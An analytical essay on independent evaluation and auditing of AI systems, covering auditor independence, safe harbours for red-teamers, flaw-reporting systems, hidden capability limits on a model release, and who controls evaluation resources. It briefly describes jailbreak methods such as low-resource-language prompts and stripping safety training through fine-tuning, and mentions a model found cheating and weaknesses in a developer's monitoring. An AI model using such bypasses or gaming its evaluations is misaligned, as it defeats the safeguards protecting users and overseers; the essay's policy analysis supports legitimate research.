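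They may still be right. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, had already warned that without a definition of an audit, people cannot easily verify a claim that an AI system has passed one. Disclosure and outside review of quality would burden Schellman and A-LIGN too, so the firms' support for these measures is fairly good evidence in their favor. Accreditation, however, would keep out competitors, so the public should want a second opinion on it. None of Desai's remedies would stop a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor.

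### Auditing without settled criteria

An accountant can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but AI auditors have nothing comparable. NIST, the US standards agency, planned a draft standard on AI testing that would avoid prescribing particular methods because they were changing quickly. A network of government institutes produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) as shared guidance for third-party evaluators, but UK AISI reported that the network's members were still raising open questions about how to evaluate AI agents. Setting a standard too early could make bad tests hard to replace, or lead companies to learn how to pass them.

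Much of an audit, however, does not depend on an agreed test of whether a model is safe. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it described, published bad results as well as good ones, and followed its own procedure before a release. Rules about shareholdings and consulting work don't depend on such a test either. Raji and colleagues add that existing law can supply precise questions. An auditor can investigate whether an advertising platform violates the Fair Housing Act, but will struggle to answer a question as loose as "Is there bias?"

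Because tests go out of date, Brundage and colleagues propose setting lasting goals and updating the methods used to assess them. Audit conclusions would lapse when the company changes the model or its safeguards. Evidence from accounting on detailed rules is mixed. When Belgium moved to more rule-based audit procedures, errors fell and auditors became more independent. Other research found that very detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgment.

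These replies don't answer the hardest part of the objection, which is that an auditor who holds a company to its own promises will pass a company that promised very little. Brundage and colleagues concede that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards. They mention, but don't endorse, a proposal that governments set an acceptable level of risk and private bodies work out how to meet it. Without something like that, an audit could show that a company is honest and well run, but not whether its models are safe enough to use.

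### The record of financial auditing

Supporters of AI auditing copy financial auditing more than any other profession, and it has had serious failures. Arthur Andersen sold Enron consulting services as well as audits and feared losing a lucrative client, and Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Brundage and colleagues cite this case and the 2020 collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They add that many people wrongly believe an audit guarantees there is no fraud.

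Supporters reply that regulators can learn from these failures which rules to write. Congress created the PCAOB after Enron, and Raji and colleagues cite research that auditors subject to its inspections do better work than those who are not. Another study found that the inspections improved quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market. The scandals are also a poor argument for returning to evaluations by invitation. An auditor with a legal duty can be held accountable for neglecting it, whereas an invited evaluator who misses something may have broken no rule.

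The remedy may not transfer as well to AI. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a firm that specialises in auditing them will depend on a few large clients for its fees. In other fields, auditors start to worry about their independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of their fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that an AI audit firm would find those limits hard to meet and that the threshold might have to be higher. A higher threshold would weaken the safeguard where auditors most need it. The better answer is to stop companies paying their auditors directly. The evidence on auditor pay also favours this change, and the paper asked for progress on it by the end of 2026.

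### Whether fixed rules favour large firms

Strict entry rules could exclude some of the people who know most about how AI models fail. A specialist firm with three clients would struggle to meet a limit on revenue from any one client, which a global accounting firm with thousands of customers could meet easily. Small firms also have less money to survive a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. They suggest limited legal protection, as long as at least one of the developer and the auditor remains responsible.

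Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licences. Licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service, and several studies found that changes to the licensing rules for US accountants had no meaningful effect on the accountants' quality. Other rules would burden large firms more. For example, a ban on selling consulting to audit clients would barely affect a nonprofit that has no consulting arm.

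Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do technical work within an audit, and they suggest that large professional firms team up with specialists. The lead auditor is responsible for the scope and the conclusions, so if the lead is always a big firm, specialists may find the problems but have little say in how the report describes them. The paper's idea of separate endorsements for skills such as biosecurity or alignment could help if a small team with the right endorsement can lead an audit in its own field and sign the findings.

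## The case for open access for independent researchers

Companies choose their embedded evaluators, and a professional body would decide who counts as an accredited auditor. Supporters of open access think accountability also needs people nobody has selected, so a graduate student, a journalist or an artist should be able to test an AI system and publish the result without the developer's invitation. A company's own staff and its few invited testers can't test every language, profession and kind of misuse that will come up among hundreds of millions of users.

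Uninvited researchers have a good record of finding flaws in AI models already on the market. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) lists examples. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing in less widely spoken languages. Others removed a model's safety training without detection by using the developer's own fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the model further. Companies mostly got this help for free, and their terms of service often prohibited the work.

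### How companies can deter a test

In 2024, the terms of service of companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney banned many of the methods behind these discoveries, including jailbreaks (ways to bypass a model's safeguards). Enforcement was often lax, but a company could close an account without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers.

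The paper describes the case of Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, investigated what he called its "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also added a warning to its terms for users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money as a result: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

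Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access they were authorised to have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to a jailbreak, but when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing and may not cover research on bias or other unwanted behaviour.

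The documented harm to AI researchers is mostly lost accounts, not lawsuits. It is harder to know how much research was never done. Longpre et al. drew on informal discussions with colleagues, and they acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone who was frightened off altogether. The researchers they talked to described choosing milder topics, sharing results only with friends, and waiting to see what happened to those who went first.

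### The two halves of the safe harbour

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts for testing its systems. Several developers already offered one in 2024, but it usually covered only conventional security flaws, such as a way into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader, two-part promise.

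The legal half of the proposal would have the company treat the research as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no claim under copyright law, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. Most importantly, the company could not be the sole judge of good faith.

The technical half of the proposal protects researchers' accounts, since protection from lawsuits is little use to someone who can no longer log in. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, and would reinstate researchers it had suspended by mistake. Possible embarrassment over the findings would not be a valid reason to restrict research. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse traced to their access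 keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. A company unwilling to let others help decide who gets access could at least run an open appeals process.

In return, researchers would avoid harming users, stop if they came across private data, and report flaws promptly. They would then keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

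A company can waive only its own legal claims against a researcher, so it can't protect them from criminal prosecution. This matters most for tests of whether a model will produce illegal images, because making such an image may be a crime even in a test. Governments would have to provide that protection.

The legal half would place little burden on an honest company, but the technical half would require staff to review applications and appeals, and would take away some of the company's control over its own service. Unsurprisingly, companies have made more progress on the legal half.

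### Who receives a report

Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a workshop in October 2024 that conventional security testers have rules about whom to tell and when, according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. His own process for AI flaws was to write a paper and put it online.

In 2025 a larger group that included Longpre proposed a standard report form, the same legal and technical protections, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the centre as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and for what developers have done about them. The proposal responds to the problem of flaws shared by different companies' models. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but a researcher who emails one developer has warned only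 that developer.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI, had 53. Google defined four kinds of attack through prompts but accepted only three of them in its reward programme. Each developer's form covered only its own products.

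The group built a single form to replace this duplication. A researcher fills in as few as six fields and chooses the recipients, who can include several developers, security coordinators such as CERT, and public databases such as the AI Incident Database. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime regardless of intent, so the form directs people who find it to the authorities and does not accept the material itself.

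In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a demonstration of a system for reporting flaws in AI, which delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Researchers can still download a completed report and send it themselves. Recipients do not have to fix the flaw or reply, but the system makes it easier to document when a company does not respond.

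### What companies have adopted

OpenAI took the clearest step. Before the 2024 proposal was published, it read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) later found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), launched a safe harbor on January 20, 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026) to try to make legal protection for AI researchers an industry standard. Companies that sign up promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does, and they can display a banner on their HackerOne page. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support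 ‘good faith’ AI research* named no leading AI developer among the adopters and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside security research. Anthropic's policy asked researchers to do only what was needed to prove a vulnerability, and not to disclose it to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

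Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the new reporting form, but advising is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to act on the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Adoption by late 2026 was therefore partial at best, and there is no public record of a leading developer accepting both halves of the safe harbour.

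### Routes open to outsiders

European law gives vetted researchers a right to some data from large online platforms, but most outside testing of AI models depends on what access the models' owners choose to offer. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | Who qualifies | What they can test | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Anyone who accepts the terms, in a country the company serves | The model's behaviour with all its safeguards on | The company or a government |
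| Paid interface (API) | The same people, if they can pay for each use | The same behaviour in bulk and, at some companies, the effects of further training | The company or a government |
| Research credits | Applicants approved by the company or a partner | Usually whatever the paid interface offers, at lower cost | The company, and access stops when the credits run out |
| Bug bounty | People who accept the programme's rules, sometimes by invitation | Flaws that the company has declared in scope | The company |
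| Downloadable model | Anyone with enough computing power | Everything in the model, including its internals | Nobody can recall a copy, though a licence can withdraw permission to use it |
| Shared research computing | Researchers accepted by the operator | Depends on the service, and can include the internals of open models | The operator or its funders |

Credits cover the cost, but the company usually still picks the researchers. Longpre and colleagues found that rejected applicants often heard nothing back, and that many people believed knowing an OpenAI employee helped. OpenAI and others also gave credits through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing power and other resources with researchers. This puts a public body between the company and the applicant, which is closer to what supporters of open access want.

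Some bug bounties now cover more than ordinary security flaws. Anthropic includes one among its protections against people using its models to make biological weapons, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks. These programs help find holes in safeguards, but a researcher studying, for example, whether a chatbot encourages delusions may have no finding that qualifies for a reward.

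Downloadable models give outsiders the most freedom. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* listed Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI as publishing the weights of their frontier models, while Google and xAI had published only the weights of lesser models. Researchers who lack the computers to run a large open model can use the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs open models on shared machines and lets researchers inspect and change the models' internal activations remotely. It can't do this for a closed model without the developer's cooperation, so the researchers with the deepest access are often studying a different model from the one most people use.

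How much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with different amounts of access, data and computing power. When the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, more data and computing power helped more than access to the internals. When the auditor had to tell whether a language model was lying, some access to the internals was crucial. The fairness test used 1,650 small classifiers trained on artificial data, so its results may not fully apply to a commercial hiring system. They still suggest that outsiders can do good work on discrimination with ordinary access and enough money, which is encouraging because discrimination affects many people.

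### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

The strongest objection to relying on public access is that testing a public product may not show what the underlying model can do. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but extra safeguards. Only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos 5. When a request touched on dangerous cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user.

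Anthropic handled requests about building frontier language models differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, the 319-page safety document published with the model. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic might make the answer less useful by altering the prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or applying a small amount of extra training. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

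*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions to the limits. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that companies use talk of safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Mowshowitz took a milder view in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable but made a serious mistake by hiding the limits.

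Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. In a message reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company explained that it had hidden the limits because people can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so making those robust takes time. Hidden safeguards could be narrower and ready sooner. "That was the wrong tradeoff," it admitted. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) kept the limits but made them visible. It still justified them as a way to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards.

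Most customers would never have noticed the original policy, because it affected only 0.03% of all traffic. But that figure understates the effect on evaluators. Someone measuring whether Fable 5 could automate AI research would have sent the kind of request that triggered the limits. They would have received deliberately weakened answers and recorded a low score, with no way of knowing it was wrong. A visible refusal does much less damage, because the evaluator knows which results are missing.

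Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the limits still apply to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Blocked requests about frontier model development now go to Claude Opus 5. After switching, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so a careless tester could easily mistake Opus's answers for Fable's. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the paid interface names the model that answered and labels these refusals "frontier_llm". Harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the label, and Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the model produces no output.

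Even when limits are visible, open access can't replace invited testing of models without their safeguards. Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because Opus was answering Fable's blocked requests. An outsider could measure the protection in place for ordinary users, but not what Fable 5 could do for someone who stole or jailbroke it. SecureBio needed OpenAI's railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol for the same reason.

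Independent testing can cover what invited testing tends to miss, such as how a product behaves months after launch when used by people the company did not anticipate. But this access can still be cut off. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index records that the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5's suspension on national security grounds within days of its release. A study of the model could not have continued, even with a safe harbour or the company's support.

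### Whether a safe harbour would shelter misuse

Anyone trying to misuse a model could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection under a safe harbour should depend on conduct rather than status, so someone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules could not claim it. Companies would still have to prevent misuse and could still act against malicious users.

This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can examine a researcher's conduct afterwards, but weaker for suspending accounts. If a company leaves an account open while it works out whether the user is a biologist or a terrorist, the model may answer the user's questions before the company decides. The stakes have also risen since 2024. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons.

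But a safe harbour can protect researchers who test a company's filters and report what gets through, without requiring the company to switch the filters off. Any weakness they find is one a criminal could also use. Studies that need the filters off are harder cases, and for these the proposal's other option, approval in advance, looks better.

Anthropic has already begun something similar. By the time it released Mythos 5.1, it was relaxing its biology safeguards for people and organisations it had vetted through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and it planned to do the same for cybersecurity. So a company can tell some legitimate users from dangerous ones well enough to let them work. But Anthropic does the vetting itself, and a scientist who wants help with an experiment is less likely to embarrass the company than one who wants to publish the model's failures. Longpre and colleagues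 foresaw the same problem with vetting by outside organisations, since a company could pick a few friendly universities and leave out its critics. They suggested that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource help choose the partners, starting with international universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons.

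## The case that evaluation infrastructure carries its owners' priorities

Some critics think that giving access to invited evaluators, accredited auditors and independent researchers changes less than it seems to, because whoever owns the models, the computers and the money has usually already decided which dangers are worth testing for. Newcomers who rely on those resources tend to work on the same dangers. Even if METR had perfect access to Anthropic and could publish whatever it liked, someone in Nairobi who had lost money to an AI-written scam might be no better off.

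### Capture without censorship

Whittaker (2021) argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that the celebrated advances in AI over the previous decade came mainly from huge concentrations of data and computing power, held by a few large companies, rather than from scientific breakthroughs. Academics who wanted to study modern AI therefore depended on the companies whose products they were studying. In her account, this gave the companies a say in what everyone else knows, and doesn't know, about AI and the business behind it.

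Whittaker draws a parallel with the Cold War, when the US military shaped what American academics studied and punished some who dissented. The modern ties are friendlier, and Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists some of her examples, including industry-sponsored PhDs, company offices on campus, and a partnership between Amazon and the National Science Foundation to define "fairness". Whittaker wrote that companies also fund and promote their weakest critics, and offer "AI bias bounties" that treat discrimination as a fault in the code. This makes engineers the judges of bias and excludes scholars who understand racial inequality but have no training in computer science.

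Adan and colleagues call this structural capture. They say researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody at the company censors them. Free research credits can create this dependence. In a social media thread, Whittaker wrote that academics who can't pay full price get cheap or free access by tying themselves to a big company, and argued that current proposals to fix this would "extend, not dilute" the industry's control.

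The argument is hard to test, because studies that researchers were afraid to start leave no record. Her claim about scientific breakthroughs is open to dispute, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it, because the owner of a closed model can stop others from testing it, whatever made the model good.

METR's record is mixed evidence. It published weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and described how often OpenAI's model cheated, so its dependence on the companies has not stopped it from reporting problems. But both companies already treated loss of control as a serious danger. An evaluator can reach its answers independently and still take its questions from people who think as the company does. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* cites evidence of more direct pressure, in which AI companies have retaliated against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers.

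### The paradox of participation

Universities in rich countries have some power to bargain with AI companies. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) wrote about groups with less bargaining power: the governments, researchers and campaigners of the Global South. The term "Global South" loosely covers poorer countries, many of them former colonies, and Png warns that it hides large differences among them. International bodies had begun to invite these groups into discussions about governing AI, but she doubted that the invitations would change much.

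Png took the phrase "paradox of participation" from earlier research on development projects, which had found little evidence that taking part improved life for the most vulnerable people over the long term. The paradox is that a group can have its fair share of seats while the harms to it continue, because others still allocate the resources, set the agenda and make the decisions. Png sees a seat as only the first step, because the purpose of inclusion is to redistribute those powers.

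Whoever controls the agenda determines which harms are discussed. Png lists several that the main forums neglected, including the treatment of low-paid workers who label data for AI systems, the mining of minerals for the hardware, and the practice of testing products where legal protection is weak. Cambridge Analytica, for instance, used its election tools in Kenya and Nigeria before it used them in Western democracies.

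Some harms are also hard for outsiders to recognise. A government smart identity card reminds some South Africans of the population register that the apartheid state used to segregate them by race. A foreign reviewer could check the card against every rule in a European privacy handbook and miss this association.

Png therefore wants people from the Global South to have recognised authority in interpreting local harms, and the means to challenge arrangements that exclude them and build alternatives. She adds that organisers often expect civil society groups to contribute without pay, and that invitations should come with money. *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, by the digital rights group TEDIC, reached a similar verdict on the AI summits from Bletchley to Paris, describing civil society's participation in such processes, particularly from the Global South,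 as "largely symbolic".

### Which harms count as safety

Many of the people who test leading models come from the AI safety community, and critics think this community and its funders have set the agenda for everyone else. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues traced the community's origins to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to concern about existential risks, threats to humanity's survival. Its ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same study to describe close networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation, and a small group with outsized influence on policy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* is milder. It suggests that researchers who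 built their own intellectual community outside universities avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

Funders can steer a field without rejecting any proposals. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a computational paper can cost less than a thousand dollars, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. When a call for proposals names technical topics, researchers who would have studied people don't apply. The paper's examples are OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, so the criticism applies to companies and governments as well as philanthropists.

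In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro make the most detailed version of this charge. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. They think the usual definition of AI safety repeats this mistake by counting a threat to everyone as a catastrophe but harm to Black people as bias, which is treated as someone else's responsibility.

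Researchers used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics research. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

The definitions produced part of this result. Each paper could belong to only one class, and discrimination came under ethics, while safety meant work on problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. A paper about racial bias was therefore very likely to count as ethics. Silva and Oduro say they adopted the definition institutions already use, which is fair, but the count then mostly confirms that researchers follow that definition.

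Silva and Oduro's evidence about company policy is stronger. Leading developers publish frameworks specifying which findings would oblige them to add safeguards. Most of these frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users in housing, employment or the courts. Silva and Oduro note two exceptions, Cohere and NVIDIA. Under NVIDIA's framework, an independent ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale". Companies build many of their tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, so they have less reason to test for harms that have no threshold.

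It is less clear that safety research has taken anything away from the study of present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses the name "Distraction Argument" for the charge that a focus on unlikely disasters diverts talent, money and attention from injuries people are suffering now. The paper takes no side on it. Its own collection, which covers much the same years, contains 2,874 papers purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics. Safety has grown faster, but that alone doesn't show that ethics would otherwise have had the money, since some of safety's funders might have spent it on something other than AI.

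### Why some people test for catastrophe first

Silva and Oduro quote two well-known answers to their complaint. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once humans are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence would be a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Even someone who accepts this ranking has to divide a budget, because spending it all on the largest danger would leave smaller ones untested even when they are cheap to test for.

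A better reply is that severe risks might otherwise have no testers at all. People who suffer discrimination can complain, sue or join a study, although they often don't know that an algorithm rejected them. Outsiders can also do useful work on discrimination with ordinary access and enough data. An engineered virus that doesn't exist yet has no victims who could complain. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol could get past DNA screening, and it is hard to see who would have found this if OpenAI and the safety community had not already been worried about biological weapons.

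Others deny that AI safety is as narrow as its critics say. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed the research and found a wide range of motivations, well beyond existential risk. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that any project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on discrimination plainly qualifies under this view. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk in ways that conflict with this view.

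AI ethics and AI safety researchers could share many of their tools. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who study a model's internals are both trying to make opaque systems understandable. Both fields also need ways for people to supervise complex systems. Yet about 83% of the collaborations in the network they studied were within a single field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

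Testing models in more languages is a good area for cooperation. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that models produce more harmful content in languages with little training data. People who speak these languages at home therefore get less protection than English speakers, and attackers can use the same languages to get around safeguards. One set of tests could address both concerns, but someone would still have to decide which languages to include and what to count as harm.

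### Four questions about who is in charge

In November 2026, Adan and colleagues published PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), a framework for examining who makes such decisions.

The authors divide power into design authority over the test and infrastructure authority over the resources behind it. They further divide design authority into framework authority and content authority. People with framework authority set the rules, including what counts as harm, which measures to use and how to score the answers. People with only content authority contribute tasks, data or translations to a framework that others have set.

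Access covers who is eligible, how long they can use the resources, whether they can renew, and whether they run the models themselves or receive outputs from someone else. Adequacy covers both rigour and fit, since a rigorous test may still be wrong for the place where people will use the system. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and move on to the next model without anyone's approval.

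The two kinds of power combine in four ways, which Adan and colleagues call configurations.

| Configuration | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | African hospitals that supplied scans to a Spanish study |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or the evaluator has none | AfroBench, a test of 64 African languages that ran on company credits |
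| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that tested speech recognition |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator runs the tests | The EU AI Office in a joint exercise |

More computing power would help Sunbird do more of what it already does, but it would change little for the hospitals unless they also gained the expertise and authority to design a study. The framework also fits evaluators in rich countries, though the paper doesn't apply it to them. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fall between dependent innovation and constrained independence, because METR controlled only some of the resources.

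### What happened in twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough public documentation to answer at least two of the four questions. Two of the 12 assessed other people's tests or published evidence and ran no models.

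Three researchers independently coded every project using the same definitions, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They used descriptive categories because numerical scores would have suggested more precision than the documents allowed.

Four projects counted as extractive collaborations, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. Projects in which Africans controlled the design but not the resources had at most partial independence. Only two projects, Sunbird's and SAfriSenti, had high independence. For SAfriSenti, South African universities built a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five southern African languages, using their own hardware, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

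The Spanish study best shows that computing power is only part of the problem. Researchers in Barcelona wanted to know whether a model that reads fetal ultrasound scans would work in poorer hospitals. Hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria supplied scans from 120 patients, and ten people from African institutions received credit as co-authors for collecting images. All the analysis took place in Spain, on a single ordinary graphics card. The African hospitals could perhaps have afforded the card, but they had no role in designing the study or analysing its results.

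Where hardware did matter, the supply was precarious. IrokoBench, which translated three tests into 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of support. Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, ran partly on free credits from OpenAI, where several of its co-authors worked. Uhura translated existing English tests, so it may have imported their assumptions about what was worth asking. Kenyan critics raised a similar objection to HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, saying it neglected tropical diseases. They proposed an alternative, but nobody has run it.

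All twelve projects relied on resources that would run out. None documented access to the internals of a closed model or to a company's model before release, so their findings came too late to affect the decision to launch.

### Kenya's part in the joint tests

To test whether poverty explains all this, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, most of whose ten members are rich. They recorded what each institute designed and whether it ran any models.

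The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024. Singapore and the UK also led parts of the next two, in February and July 2025, and Japan helped lead the one in February. In every exercise, the leaders ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya, the network's only African member, and Canada were the only members with no record of running a model in any of the three exercises.

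In the February exercise, Singapore tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Kenyan staff labelled the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis for that language. They found that models sometimes added a warning but still gave part of the harmful instructions. The institutes had discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore wrote the guide for applying them and built the scoring tools.

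Kenya did more in July, when the subject was AI agents. It wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, with tools for the agents to use. Only one other institute outside the leaders added new tasks. Kenya's staff also translated the test data, labelled results and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Of the four institutes outside the leaders that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya did not also run models.

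Kenya's tasks usefully brought regional risks into the exercise, but they went into a strand on data leakage and fraud that Singapore led, and others had set the categories of harm. The records also show no right for Kenya to rerun the tasks when a new model appears, which is a serious gap for a country that wants to know whether AI-assisted fraud is getting worse.

Kenya was well placed to notice problems with the scoring but not to fix them. Automated judges disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on which model did the scoring. In most risk categories, they disagreed most on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No member institute represented Telugu or Hindi, because India does not belong to the network.

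Singapore used two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, so a refusal by AI companies cannot explain how the work was divided in February. Gemma, the smaller model, runs on a single data-centre graphics card. Kenya's position therefore seems to have depended at least as much on how the institutes organised the exercise as on access to models, which makes it easier to change. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand, including its scoring. Organisers would also check the automated judges in each language, and participants could publish separately and keep using the tools they helped to build.

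NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US centre takes part in the network to advance technical practices that "reflect American values", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests. Any government might say the same, but Kenya, for example, presumably has less of the equipment needed to pursue its interests.

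### How far the evidence goes

Adan and colleagues worked from public documents, and the institute that leads an exercise may describe its own work more fully than its partners'. Kenya may therefore have run models even if the records don't mention it. The documents also can't show whether an institute wanted a bigger role. Canada, a rich country with a strong AI research community, may simply have agreed to handle Cantonese and Farsi, and Kenya may have made a similar choice. Adan and colleagues plan to conduct interviews, which would help settle this.

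Twelve projects are too few for statistics, and the sample includes only projects that left good records. Two of them are work by Kenya and its partners in the joint exercises, so the comparison with the network isn't a fully separate check. The paper acknowledges that its main finding is also partly circular. It counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so evaluators without their own resources could hardly have scored well. The individual cases are more persuasive than the overall pattern, particularly the Barcelona study, where a lack of equipment explains very little.

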